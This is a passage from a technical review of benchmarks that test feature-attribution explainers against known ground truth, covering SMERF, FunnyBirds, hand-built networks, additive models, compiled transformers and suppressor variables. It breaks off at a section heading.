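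$$\text{share of changed predictions} \;\begin{cases} \ge a_1 + a_2 - 1 & \text{if the labels differ} \\ \le (1-a_1) + (1-a_2) & \text{if the labels are the same} \end{cases}$$

If accuracy is 99% in both groups, removing the box changes the prediction for at least 98% of images in the first case and at most 2% in the second. High accuracy on flipped labels gives only a lower limit of this kind.

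Checking the groups separately is important. Five features that can each be present or absent form 32 groups, and if the groups are equally common, a network that fails completely in one of them can still have an overall accuracy of 96.9%. The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so 20 features form more than a million groups.

These limits apply to predicted labels, so an irrelevant letter may still shift the network's score. Comparing the groups' average scores would reveal such a shift, but Kim and colleagues compare only accuracies.

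### Ten explainers on the checked networks

They applied ten explainers, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP for neural networks. They blurred each attribution map, kept as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the relevant objects contain, and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between these pixels and the objects. They counted an IoU above 0.5 as correct, a threshold they call lenient.

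| | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | above 0.5 for most explainers | below 0.5 for all ten |
| Lowest IoU in any group | every explainer has failures | lower than for the simple rules, for every explainer |

For the large box, an IoU of 0.5 means that about 67 of the 100 selected pixels lie inside it. This is hard to achieve if the network recognises the box by its outline, which has 36 pixels. If an explanation highlighted exactly those pixels and the other 64 selected pixels lay outside the box, its IoU would be only 36/164, or 0.22. Blurring reduces this problem because it spreads attribution into the interior.

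IoU can also be high when some of the attribution falls on the wrong object. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the pixels of the relevant object score 1 and those of an irrelevant object 0.8. The selection contains only the relevant object, so its IoU is 1, even though the irrelevant object receives 24% of the total attribution. They therefore also report the attribution share, again with a threshold of 0.5. By this measure, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well on the simple rules and narrowly reached the threshold on the complex ones. DeepLIFT and LRP both pass the output back through the network layer by layer, and DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a baseline input. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related method DeconvNet fell short even on the simple rules.

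The black background probably accounts for part of this difference. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline every background pixel gets a score of zero. The gradient has no such factor, so it can give background pixels nonzero scores. Those scores may be correct, since brightening a background pixel could change the network's output. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every explainer scored far below the threshold in its worst group, even for the simple rules. These networks were 93% to 99% accurate.

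Under Complex-CR2, images with the large box and the letter B provide particularly good evidence of explanation error. They are negative because the small box is missing. Removing the large box would make them positive, but changing the letter would make no difference. Of 15 explainers, counting variants separately, 13 had their lowest attribution share in this group. All 15 gave the large box less than half of the attribution, and most gave more to the letter than to the box.

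A different definition of importance could explain some attribution on the letter, but probably not this much. Suppose the network's output for the negative class is 1 for the box alone, 0 for the letter alone, 1 for both together and $u$ for an empty image, which the rule leaves undefined. The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-u) + (1-0)\bigr] = 1 - \tfrac{u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0-u) + (1-1)\bigr] = -\tfrac{u}{2}$$

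If we ignore the signs, the box's share is $1-u/2$, which is at least one half for any $u$ between 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues needed a larger network to reach near-perfect accuracy on the complex rules, which complicates the comparison with the simple ones. But they found the same drop when they repeated the experiments with two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG-16. The drop also remained in networks they trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to mislead a network).

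Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in an image, whichever rule the network followed, so a user who didn't already know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

### Removing one part of a bird

SMERF infers which features a network uses from a rule and how well the network follows it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead measures each feature's importance on the network itself. Its dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn from 26 part designs. To measure a part's importance, Hesse et al. remove it from the scene and record how much the target class's logit (the network's score before conversion to a probability) falls.

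The single-deletion test ranks the five parts by measured importance and by summed attribution, then calculates the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relationship on average and 1 means the same order in every image.

Hesse and colleagues also score explanations against the data ground truth. Some subsets of parts are enough to identify a species, and they assume that a network with an accuracy close to 1 must use at least one such subset. For each image, the data check finds the sufficient subset that best matches the explanation and calculates what fraction of that subset the explanation highlights. The table compares this check with the single-deletion test for the *FunnyBirds* networks. Their accuracies are 99% for VGG-16, 100% for ResNet-50 and 98% for ViT, a vision transformer. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient,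 and RISE covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

| Explainer | VGG-16, data check | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, data check | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT, data check | ViT, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
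| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On ResNet-50, the absolute values of Integrated Gradients score 0.95 on the data check, but they rank the parts in an order that barely correlates with the parts' measured importance ($\rho \approx 0.06$). The two tests measure different things, and an explanation can pass the data check by highlighting all five parts. An evaluator who relied on the data check and the network's perfect accuracy would have rated this explainer much higher than one who also measured the importance of the parts.

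Hesse and colleagues conclude that every explainer they examined is weak on correctness. They suggest this may be because existing methods cannot reliably convey relative importance, or because a single attribution map is too simple to describe the network.

LIME scores 0 on the single-deletion test only because Hesse and colleagues reduce its output to a mask of important and unimportant pixels, which has no ranking to test. The way explanations are represented also affects the scores of ProtoPNet, a network that explains its predictions by pointing to similar patches in training images. Hesse and colleagues represented these patches as rectangles and found that ProtoPNet's explanations scored poorly on correctness. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński used the network's similarity maps instead in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), and the scores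 changed enough for them to question the original conclusions. Researchers still evaluate newer networks of this type on the benchmark, for example in *ProtoQuant* (2026).

### Removals that create unfamiliar inputs

When researchers paint over part of an ordinary photograph, the network may react to the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing feature. Zhou and colleagues had raised a similar objection to removing dogs from test images. Hesse and colleagues avoid the problem by rendering the scene again without the part, so the picture shows whatever was behind it. They also removed zero to five randomly chosen parts from each image in half of the training set. When an incomplete bird could belong to several species, they trained the network to treat those species as equally likely.

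Hase, Xie and Bansal applied the same idea to text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They doubled each training batch by adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does something similar with patches of natural photographs.

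Training on birds with missing parts makes the measurement more reliable, but it also changes which parts the network uses. A network trained on many birds without tails cannot depend on tails alone, so it learns to use other parts as well. One trained only on complete birds might need just two or three parts. An explainer that works well on the first network may not work as well on the second.

### When either of two features is enough

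Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the single-deletion test treats a network as if it processed each part separately, which real networks need not do. Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is active and 0 otherwise, and an input where both are active. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1:

$$g_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0, \qquad g_2 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$$

Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so single removals give $(0,0)$, as if the model used neither feature. Removing both reduces the output to 0. In the Shapley calculation, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. An evaluator who took the single-removal scores as ground truth for the model would count the Shapley values as an error, even though both calculations are exact.

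This kind of redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. Each species has 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in only one part, because there are 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The other 49 species are a random draw from the remaining 2,591 combinations, so there is about a 67% chance that none of them is a neighbour. A bird of such a species can still be identified after any one part is removed. An ideal network would keep its probability at 1 after each such removal, and all five importances would be zero if they were measured in probabilities. Hesse and colleagues use logits, which can fall even when the probability stays close to 1.

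Some of the other tests remove several parts at once. The deletion check removes every part the explanation highlights and records whether the prediction changes. In the example with two features, an explanation that highlighted both would score well. But the distractibility test treats a part as unimportant if removing it alone lowers the target score by less than 5%, so both features would count as unimportant and the same explanation would lose marks for highlighting them. Since a bird has only five removable parts, an evaluator could resolve this disagreement by rendering all 32 combinations and calculating exact Shapley values.

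Redundancy also affects SMERF. Under Complex-CR1, an image with the letter B and both boxes is positive. Kim and colleagues count the two boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, because their rule uses the letter only when the small box is missing. But when the large box is present, either the small box or a B is enough to make the label positive, so removing the small box from this image would not change its label.

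The network learns which images are positive, not the order in which the rule considers the objects. It could therefore use the letter in this image and still classify every group correctly. In each of the four conditional rules, two of the ten groups contain a box that is treated as relevant even though removing it would leave the label unchanged. Some of the low scores on complex rules may therefore come from correct explanations. This doesn't apply to the Complex-CR2 images with a large box and a B, where removing the box changes the label.

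### From birds to silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds method to other types of data. For a component $S_j$ of the input $x$, they define its importance as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input without the component. They used this formula in three settings:

- Black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. Some species differed only in colour, so the number of classes dropped from 50 to 47.
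- Time series that record the distance from the bird's centre to each point along its outline.
- Tables with three numerical features, where the label depends on a weighted sum of their sines.

The models had F1 scores of 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98 respectively. Only the last is near-perfect, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the evaluation is still valid because $g$ comes from the model's own behaviour. If $g$ is an acceptable definition of $M$, they are comparing $E$ with $M$ directly, so classifier error does not affect the comparison.

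The table shows the average scores of the nine explainers. The similarity score, described earlier, sums the smaller of the two values for each feature. The AUC is a variant of attribution AUC that samples the irrelevant positions at random. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives rules from the model's behaviour around one input.

| Explainer | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Outlines, similarity | Outlines, AUC | Tables, similarity |
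|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
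| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

On the silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background and raises the AUC, but both methods still distribute the attribution wrongly among the bird's parts. The averages also describe few individual images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation of the similarity score is 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, so most images must have scored near 0 or 1.

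The removals may also be less clean than in the original pictures. An eye lies inside the silhouette, so setting its pixels to zero would leave a hole in the head that a bird rendered without eyes doesn't have. In the time series, removing a wing changes the length of the outline and can shift the points that follow. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that distances remain comparable, but this does not prevent the shift.

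### Explainers that share the benchmark's definition

The plain gradient's similarity of 0.980 on the tables is by far the best result, but it follows largely from how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define removing a feature for the tables. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and they "remove" it by lowering it one step. The resulting $g_j$ is approximately 0.01 times the derivative of the output with respect to feature $j$, and the plain gradient computes that same derivative.

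Their labelling rule shows how much this definition matters. A row is positive if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

For $x = (1, 0.5, 0.5)$, the three terms are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09, so the first feature supplies about 65% of the sum. Setting it to zero would reduce the sum from 0.77 to 0.27 and make the row negative. But the sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for $x_2$ and 0.0014 for $x_3$. If the network's output follows the sum, the benchmark's definition assigns the first feature about 1% of the importance.

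Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP explain how the output differs from its value at a baseline of zero. They would give the first feature much more credit, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Their scores of about 0.6 therefore do not show that they misdescribe the network, because they may measure something different from what the gradient measures.

More generally, an explainer that removed one component at a time in the same way as the benchmark would get a perfect score on any network. RISE is similar, because it also hides parts of the input and records the output. It has the highest similarity on the time series and the highest single-deletion score of any explainer on the vision transformer in FunnyBirds. These results may reflect a real advantage, but may also come partly from the definition RISE shares with the benchmark.

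An evaluator can test whether the definition matters for a particular input by removing components in pairs. For components $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus S_i) - f(x \setminus S_j) + f(x \setminus (S_i \cup S_j))$$

In the example where either feature is enough, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the interactions are zero for all pairs and larger sets, each component contributes the same amount whichever others are present, so single removals and Shapley values agree as long as both remove components in the same way. A mismatch between SHAP and the benchmark would then come from error in SHAP's estimates.

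## What do explainers get wrong when the model is built by hand?

An evaluator can intervene on a trained network to measure what it depends on, but has to choose what to remove and what to replace it with. Researchers who set a network's weights by hand know its rule without measuring it. If that rule is also the labelling rule, the classifier makes no errors, so all of the measured discrepancy between the explanation and the rule is explanation error. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call such comparisons white-box checks.

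### A network that counts colours

After their two-image demonstration, Zhang and colleagues built AttributionLab's networks by hand. The main network identifies the most common colour in an image other than the background's. Each image has four patches on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Every patch has its own colour, but about half of its pixels, chosen at random, keep the background colour.

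The network is made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them can test whether an integer $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

For $i=4$, the result is $1-0=1$ when $x=5$, $2-1=1$ when $x=6$, and 0 when $x$ is 4 or less. Subtracting two such tests gives a unit that fires on a single integer $N$:

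$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

A colour consists of three integers, so the detector for the colour $(R,G,B)$ combines three of these units:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr)$$

Each colour detector outputs 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. The network applies a detector for each colour to every pixel, further convolutional layers add up the results, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities. In the simplest version, all the weights in the summing layers are 1. Training would hardly ever produce such weights, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version in which they set some weights at random and calculated the others so that every pixel still counts exactly once.

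Trained networks often react unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that fire when a pixel is neither the background colour nor a colour to be counted. These channels have random connections to the counting layers, so a pixel of an unfamiliar colour can change any of the counts. The channels do not fire on the dataset's images, and the network's accuracy is 100%.

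### Which output does the ground truth describe?

Two properties of the network determine the ground truth. Adding a coloured pixel to the background, or removing one, always changes the network's output (sensitivity), and every such pixel changes it equally (symmetry). Zhang and colleagues therefore assign +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other colours, and 0 to the background.

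These values fit the counts better than the probabilities. Let $n_k$ be the count for colour $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. If the counts enter the softmax unscaled, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{n_k}}{\sum_l e^{n_l}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_1}{\partial n_j} = -p_1 p_j \quad (j \neq 1)$$

Suppose the second colour has 100 pixels and the third has 90. A pixel of the second colour then affects the winner's probability $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much as a pixel of the third, although both have a ground truth of −1. If the explainer is applied to the winner's count instead, a faithful score for the other colours is 0, because they don't affect that count. The ground truth would be exact for the winner's count minus the other three counts, but the network doesn't output that difference.

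The comparison is more reliable when it ignores signs and measures only whether the attribution falls on coloured pixels, which Zhang and colleagues call the overall ground truth.

### How the explainers scored

Zhang and colleagues calculated soft precision and recall separately for positive, negative and overall ground truth. Before calculating recall, they scaled each map so that its largest score was 1. This makes recall sensitive to outliers. If an explainer gave one coloured pixel a score of 10 and all the others a score of 1, its precision would be perfect but its recall only about 0.1.

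DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it did well on the overall ground truth and poorly on the positive and negative ones. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation had high recall on the winning colour, but Grad-CAM lost precision because enlarging its coarse map spreads attribution onto the background.

Neither of them identified the pixels that count against the winner. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods usually start from the score before the softmax, which the other colours do not affect. By that account, omitting these pixels is faithful to the output that the methods explain, though it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the probability was not higher. IBA, which adds noise inside the network to find the information a prediction needs, cannot produce negative scores.

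LIME's results depended heavily on how the image was divided into segments, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. Its precision and recall differed noticeably between two standard segmentation algorithms, and the newer Segment Anything Model improved both substantially.

### What unfamiliar colours do to explainers and metrics

Integrated Gradients usually uses a black baseline. Black looks almost the same as the dark grey background, but the network treats it as an unfamiliar colour. In a black image the extra channels fire at every pixel, and changing a pixel from black to dark grey switches them off. Integrated Gradients has to attribute the resulting change in the output to pixels, so it gives background pixels positive and negative scores that look random. When Zhang and colleagues used dark grey as the baseline, background pixels scored exactly zero and precision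 rose considerably.

The scores with the black baseline correctly describe how the output for the image differs from the output for a black picture, but users seldom want to know that. DeepSHAP also used a black baseline, which may have contributed to its sign errors. Occlusion, which covers one small window of the image at a time, also became more precise when it covered the window with dark grey. Its scores remained mediocre, partly because a window can contain both coloured and background pixels.

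The same difficulty affects metrics that judge an explanation by altering the image. Deletion replaces pixels in order of attribution and records how the winning class's probability falls. Insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order. Sensitivity-N replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in probability correlates with their total attribution. In all three, Zhang and colleagues used black for the replaced or missing pixels.

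Zhang and colleagues ranked eight explainers by each metric and by F1 score against the ground truth. With the extra channels, the reported rank correlations between the metric and F1 were 0.02 for Insertion, 0.47 for Deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. Without the extra channels, they were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such metrics may be inaccurate when the altered images are unfamiliar to the network.

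| Explainer | Rank by F1, positive ground truth (with extra channels) | Rank by F1, overall ground truth (without) | Rank by Deletion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| ExPerturb | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 5 | 6 |

(ExPerturb searches for a mask of fixed size that preserves the prediction.)

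The published ranks do not support this conclusion well. Deletion ranked the eight explainers in the same order both times, so its correlation with the F1 ranking rose only because the F1 ranking changed. That ranking used the positive ground truth in one case and the overall ground truth in the other. Coefficients calculated from the published ranks also differ from the reported ones. For Deletion, they are −0.19 and 0.67 instead of 0.47 and 0.61. An appendix also describes the second network as still having its extra channels. The network's design guarantees that black pixels can distort these metrics, but the experiment does not show by how much.

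Zhang and colleagues also built a network that counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The black background matches the usual baseline. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image. Adapted versions of the three metrics also agreed with the ground truth, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 1.00, although the ranking included random and constant maps, which are easy to rank last.

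Some explanations should fail even in this setting. An image with 90 white pixels gives an output of 0, the same as a black image, so its Integrated Gradients scores must sum to 0. Because the network treats all white pixels alike, each of them gets a score of 0, even though removing any one would raise the output to 29.

### A network made of "and", "or" and "not"

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional classifier by hand from logical operations. Its units limit their output to between 0 and 1, so adding two inputs gives "or", adding them and subtracting 1 gives "and", and subtracting one input from 1 gives "not". The convolutional layers recognise 6-by-6-pixel patterns, called concepts, and the layers after them assign a class according to where the concepts appear. One class requires a concept in a particular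 position, another requires it in exactly one of two positions, and a third requires it to be absent from four positions.

Brandt and colleagues find the ground truth by tracing influence back from the output to the pixels. An "and" passes its full influence to both inputs, and an "or" divides it between the active ones. This is one reasonable definition among several. For "A and (B or C)" with all three active, it gives A, B and C scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which become 1, 1/4 and 1/4 when the largest is scaled to 1.

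They tested 14 explainers, using variants of precision and recall that account for the size of the scores. The table shows seven of the explainers.

| Explainer | Precision, positive pixels | Recall, positive pixels | Precision, negative pixels | Recall, negative pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
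| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did fairly well on pixels that support the prediction but often gave negative scores to pixels that don't count against it. Ordinary precision and recall, which ignore the sign, would not have revealed this. Grad-CAM has perfect precision on negative pixels only because the metric is set to 1 for any method that never outputs a negative score. Recall is also a lenient measure here because it equals one minus the average error on the relevant pixels, so even a blank map scores above zero when the correct scores are small.

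Integrated Gradients probably benefited from how the ground truth was defined. The ground truth multiplies the influence on a supporting pixel by the pixel's brightness, and both Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and Input×Gradient also multiply by brightness. Brandt and colleagues note that darkening pixels, as Integrated Gradients does, suits classes that require a concept but not those that require its absence.

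Some of the failures have a clear cause in the network. When a required concept also appeared in an irrelevant position, Grad-CAM highlighted both copies because it works from the last convolutional layer, and only later layers check the position. For the class that requires a concept to be absent, no explainer gave a complete explanation. The units for the missing concept are inactive, and gradients generally do not pass backwards through an inactive ReLU, so these methods attribute nothing to the absence that determined the class. The weights show that this network does check for the absence, which is not known of the trained networks in the watermark experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

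### Additive explainers on additive models

LIME and SHAP describe a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, so one might expect them to do well on models that are themselves sums. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on models of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

where each $f_j$ uses a small set of features $D_j$. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, including unused ones. Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they tested PDP, which averages the output over the other features, MAPLE, which fits a local linear model with the help of decision trees, and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that takes correlations between features into account.

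A formula may contain a term such as $x_1x_2$, whose value does not divide naturally between the two features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group features that share a term and compare the explainer's total for the group with the true total. They also correct for differences in what the explainers report. SHAP, for example, measures contributions relative to the average output, so they add the average back.

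Errors grew for every explainer as the number of features and interactions increased. SHAP was the most accurate. Many runs produced no explanation because the explainer either tried inputs for which the formula is undefined or ran out of time or memory. SHAP explained 91% of the models, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME succeeded mostly on the simpler formulas, which made its average error at high dimensions misleadingly low.

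SHAP's errors in this test are relatively easy to interpret. If features in different groups do not interact, exact SHAP values with independently filled-in features add up to the right total for each group, however SHAP divides the credit within it. Any error must therefore come from estimation, such as sampling only some subsets of features or summarising the data used to fill in missing ones. SHAPR did substantially worse than SHAP on the formulas with interactions. SHAPR treats correlated features differently, but this cannot explain the gap because Carmichael and Scheirer generated all features independently. SHAPR was also used on a different selection of models, which may have contributed to the gap.

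Some of LIME's error comes from how its contributions are defined. Carmichael and Scheirer calculate them by multiplying each LIME coefficient by the feature's value. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, a linear model fitted in a narrow neighbourhood has a slope of 2, so LIME's contribution would be 2, while the true contribution is 1. The slope is correct, but multiplying it by the feature's value does not give the amount the feature adds to the output.

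They also trained additive models on real data, including house prices, criminal records, credit applications and small images of handwritten digits. The functions $f_j$ were learned, but the additive structure still shows each term's contribution. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the tabular data and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, MAPLE's from 0.270 to 0.962 and PDP's from 0.278 to 0.821. SHAPR's ranged from 0.111 to 0.209 where it could run. The features are correlated, so some of SHAPR's error may arise because it is designed to follow the data instead of the model.

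### Do failures carry over to trained networks?

Hand-set networks may not resemble trained ones, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to obtain a known ground truth. The colour detector, for example, has an unusually abrupt response. On the straight path from the background (20, 20, 20) to orange (255, 127, 0), the three values change by a total of 362, but the detector for orange stays at 0 until the remaining difference is less than 1, so its whole response occurs in the last 0.3% of the path. Integrated Gradients, when computed numerically with evenly spaced steps, could easily misjudge such a jump but might be accurate on a smoother, trained network.

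Zhang and colleagues reply that their test is a sanity check, since a method that fails in a simple environment can also be unreliable in a complex one. They also ran the explainers on VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, and found similar behaviour. For instance, DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This makes it more plausible that the fault carries over to complex models, but the pictures cannot confirm it because nobody knows which pixels VGG-16 used.

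An explainer's failure on a hand-built network proves that it isn't right about every network, but doesn't show how often it fails on trained ones. Success establishes even less, because the hand-built network may lack whatever makes the explainer fail on others. Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect on the network that counts white pixels, but it ranked the parts of a bird only slightly better than chance for the trained ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that explainers that do poorly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more higher-order interactions.

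### Transformers with known mechanisms

Researchers have also built transformers, the type of network behind language models, with known internal workings. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in a simple language called RASP into transformer weights. The program then serves as ground truth for which inputs the network uses, what steps it computes, and where in the network each step happens. Researchers have used Tracr mainly to test methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task.

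Writing the programs takes time. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried using language models to write them, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and people had to write the rest. Their collection contains 121 checked programs with their corresponding weights.

Compiled transformers face the same objection as hand-set image networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on them may not generalise to naturally trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise. It includes 85 transformers trained with an objective that makes their parts play the same roles as the parts of a compiled model. They have more attention heads than the compiled versions, including some with no role in the task, so a circuit-finding method can also fail by selecting one of those. Another transformer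 in the collection follows a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, a trained language model.

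## Can an accurate model and an exact explainer still disagree with the ground truth?

An evaluator knows exactly what a hand-built model computes but still has to decide which features count as important. Some benchmarks count only features that are associated with the label. If the model also needs other features, a correct explanation will score badly even though neither the model nor the explainer is wrong.

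### A perfect model that needs an uninformative feature

Suppose the label $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model receives two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0, and it has the same value in both features. The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 69% if the standard deviation is 2. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and is always right. With a standard deviation of 1, any model whose expected accuracy is above 84% must use $x_2$.

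Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label by itself, but it helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since the baseline for blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age. In photographs, the background may show how bright the lighting was, which helps a network judge the object in front.

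The gradient of $f$ is $(1, -1)$, so half of the attribution falls on $x_2$, and $M$ and $E$ are both $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the ground truth includes only features associated with the label, $G$ is $(1, 0)$, so the measured discrepancy is 1 and the explanation error is 0. By the formula, the whole discrepancy is classifier error, but no better classifier exists, and one that ignored $x_2$ would make more mistakes. If the designers had instead marked every feature needed to recover the label, $G$ would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and there would be no discrepancy.

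### Importance as association with the label

The argument against reading such weights as importance came from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) discuss a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A linear model may give a large weight to a measurement that contains only noise, because it uses that measurement to remove noise from another. They proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, called the activation pattern. In the example above, the output equals $z$, so the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

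Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned this idea into a criterion for explainers in general. A feature $X_j$ may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label $Y$:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

They distinguish this from importance as influence on the model's decision, which they say most explainers try to identify.

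Wilming and colleagues' benchmark uses images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label affects a patch in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor, unrelated to the label, affects the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, with 800 training and 200 validation images per dataset. They set no minimum accuracy, but the classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy at the highest signal strength.

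Even then, the averaged maps over all images for the plain weights, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked pixels in the upper right as important. LRP and two methods that shuffle a feature's values gave the upper right more importance than the lower left, where only the label and general noise affected the pixels. The activation pattern and related methods had a near-perfect attribution AUC, while LIME's stayed near 0.6.

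A linear classifier's weights are visible, so we can check whether the low scores reflect explanation error. The weights describe the classifier exactly, yet they also scored worse than the activation pattern. An explainer that reproduced them would have received the same lower score, even though its explanation of the model was correct.

### What each explainer does with the suppressor

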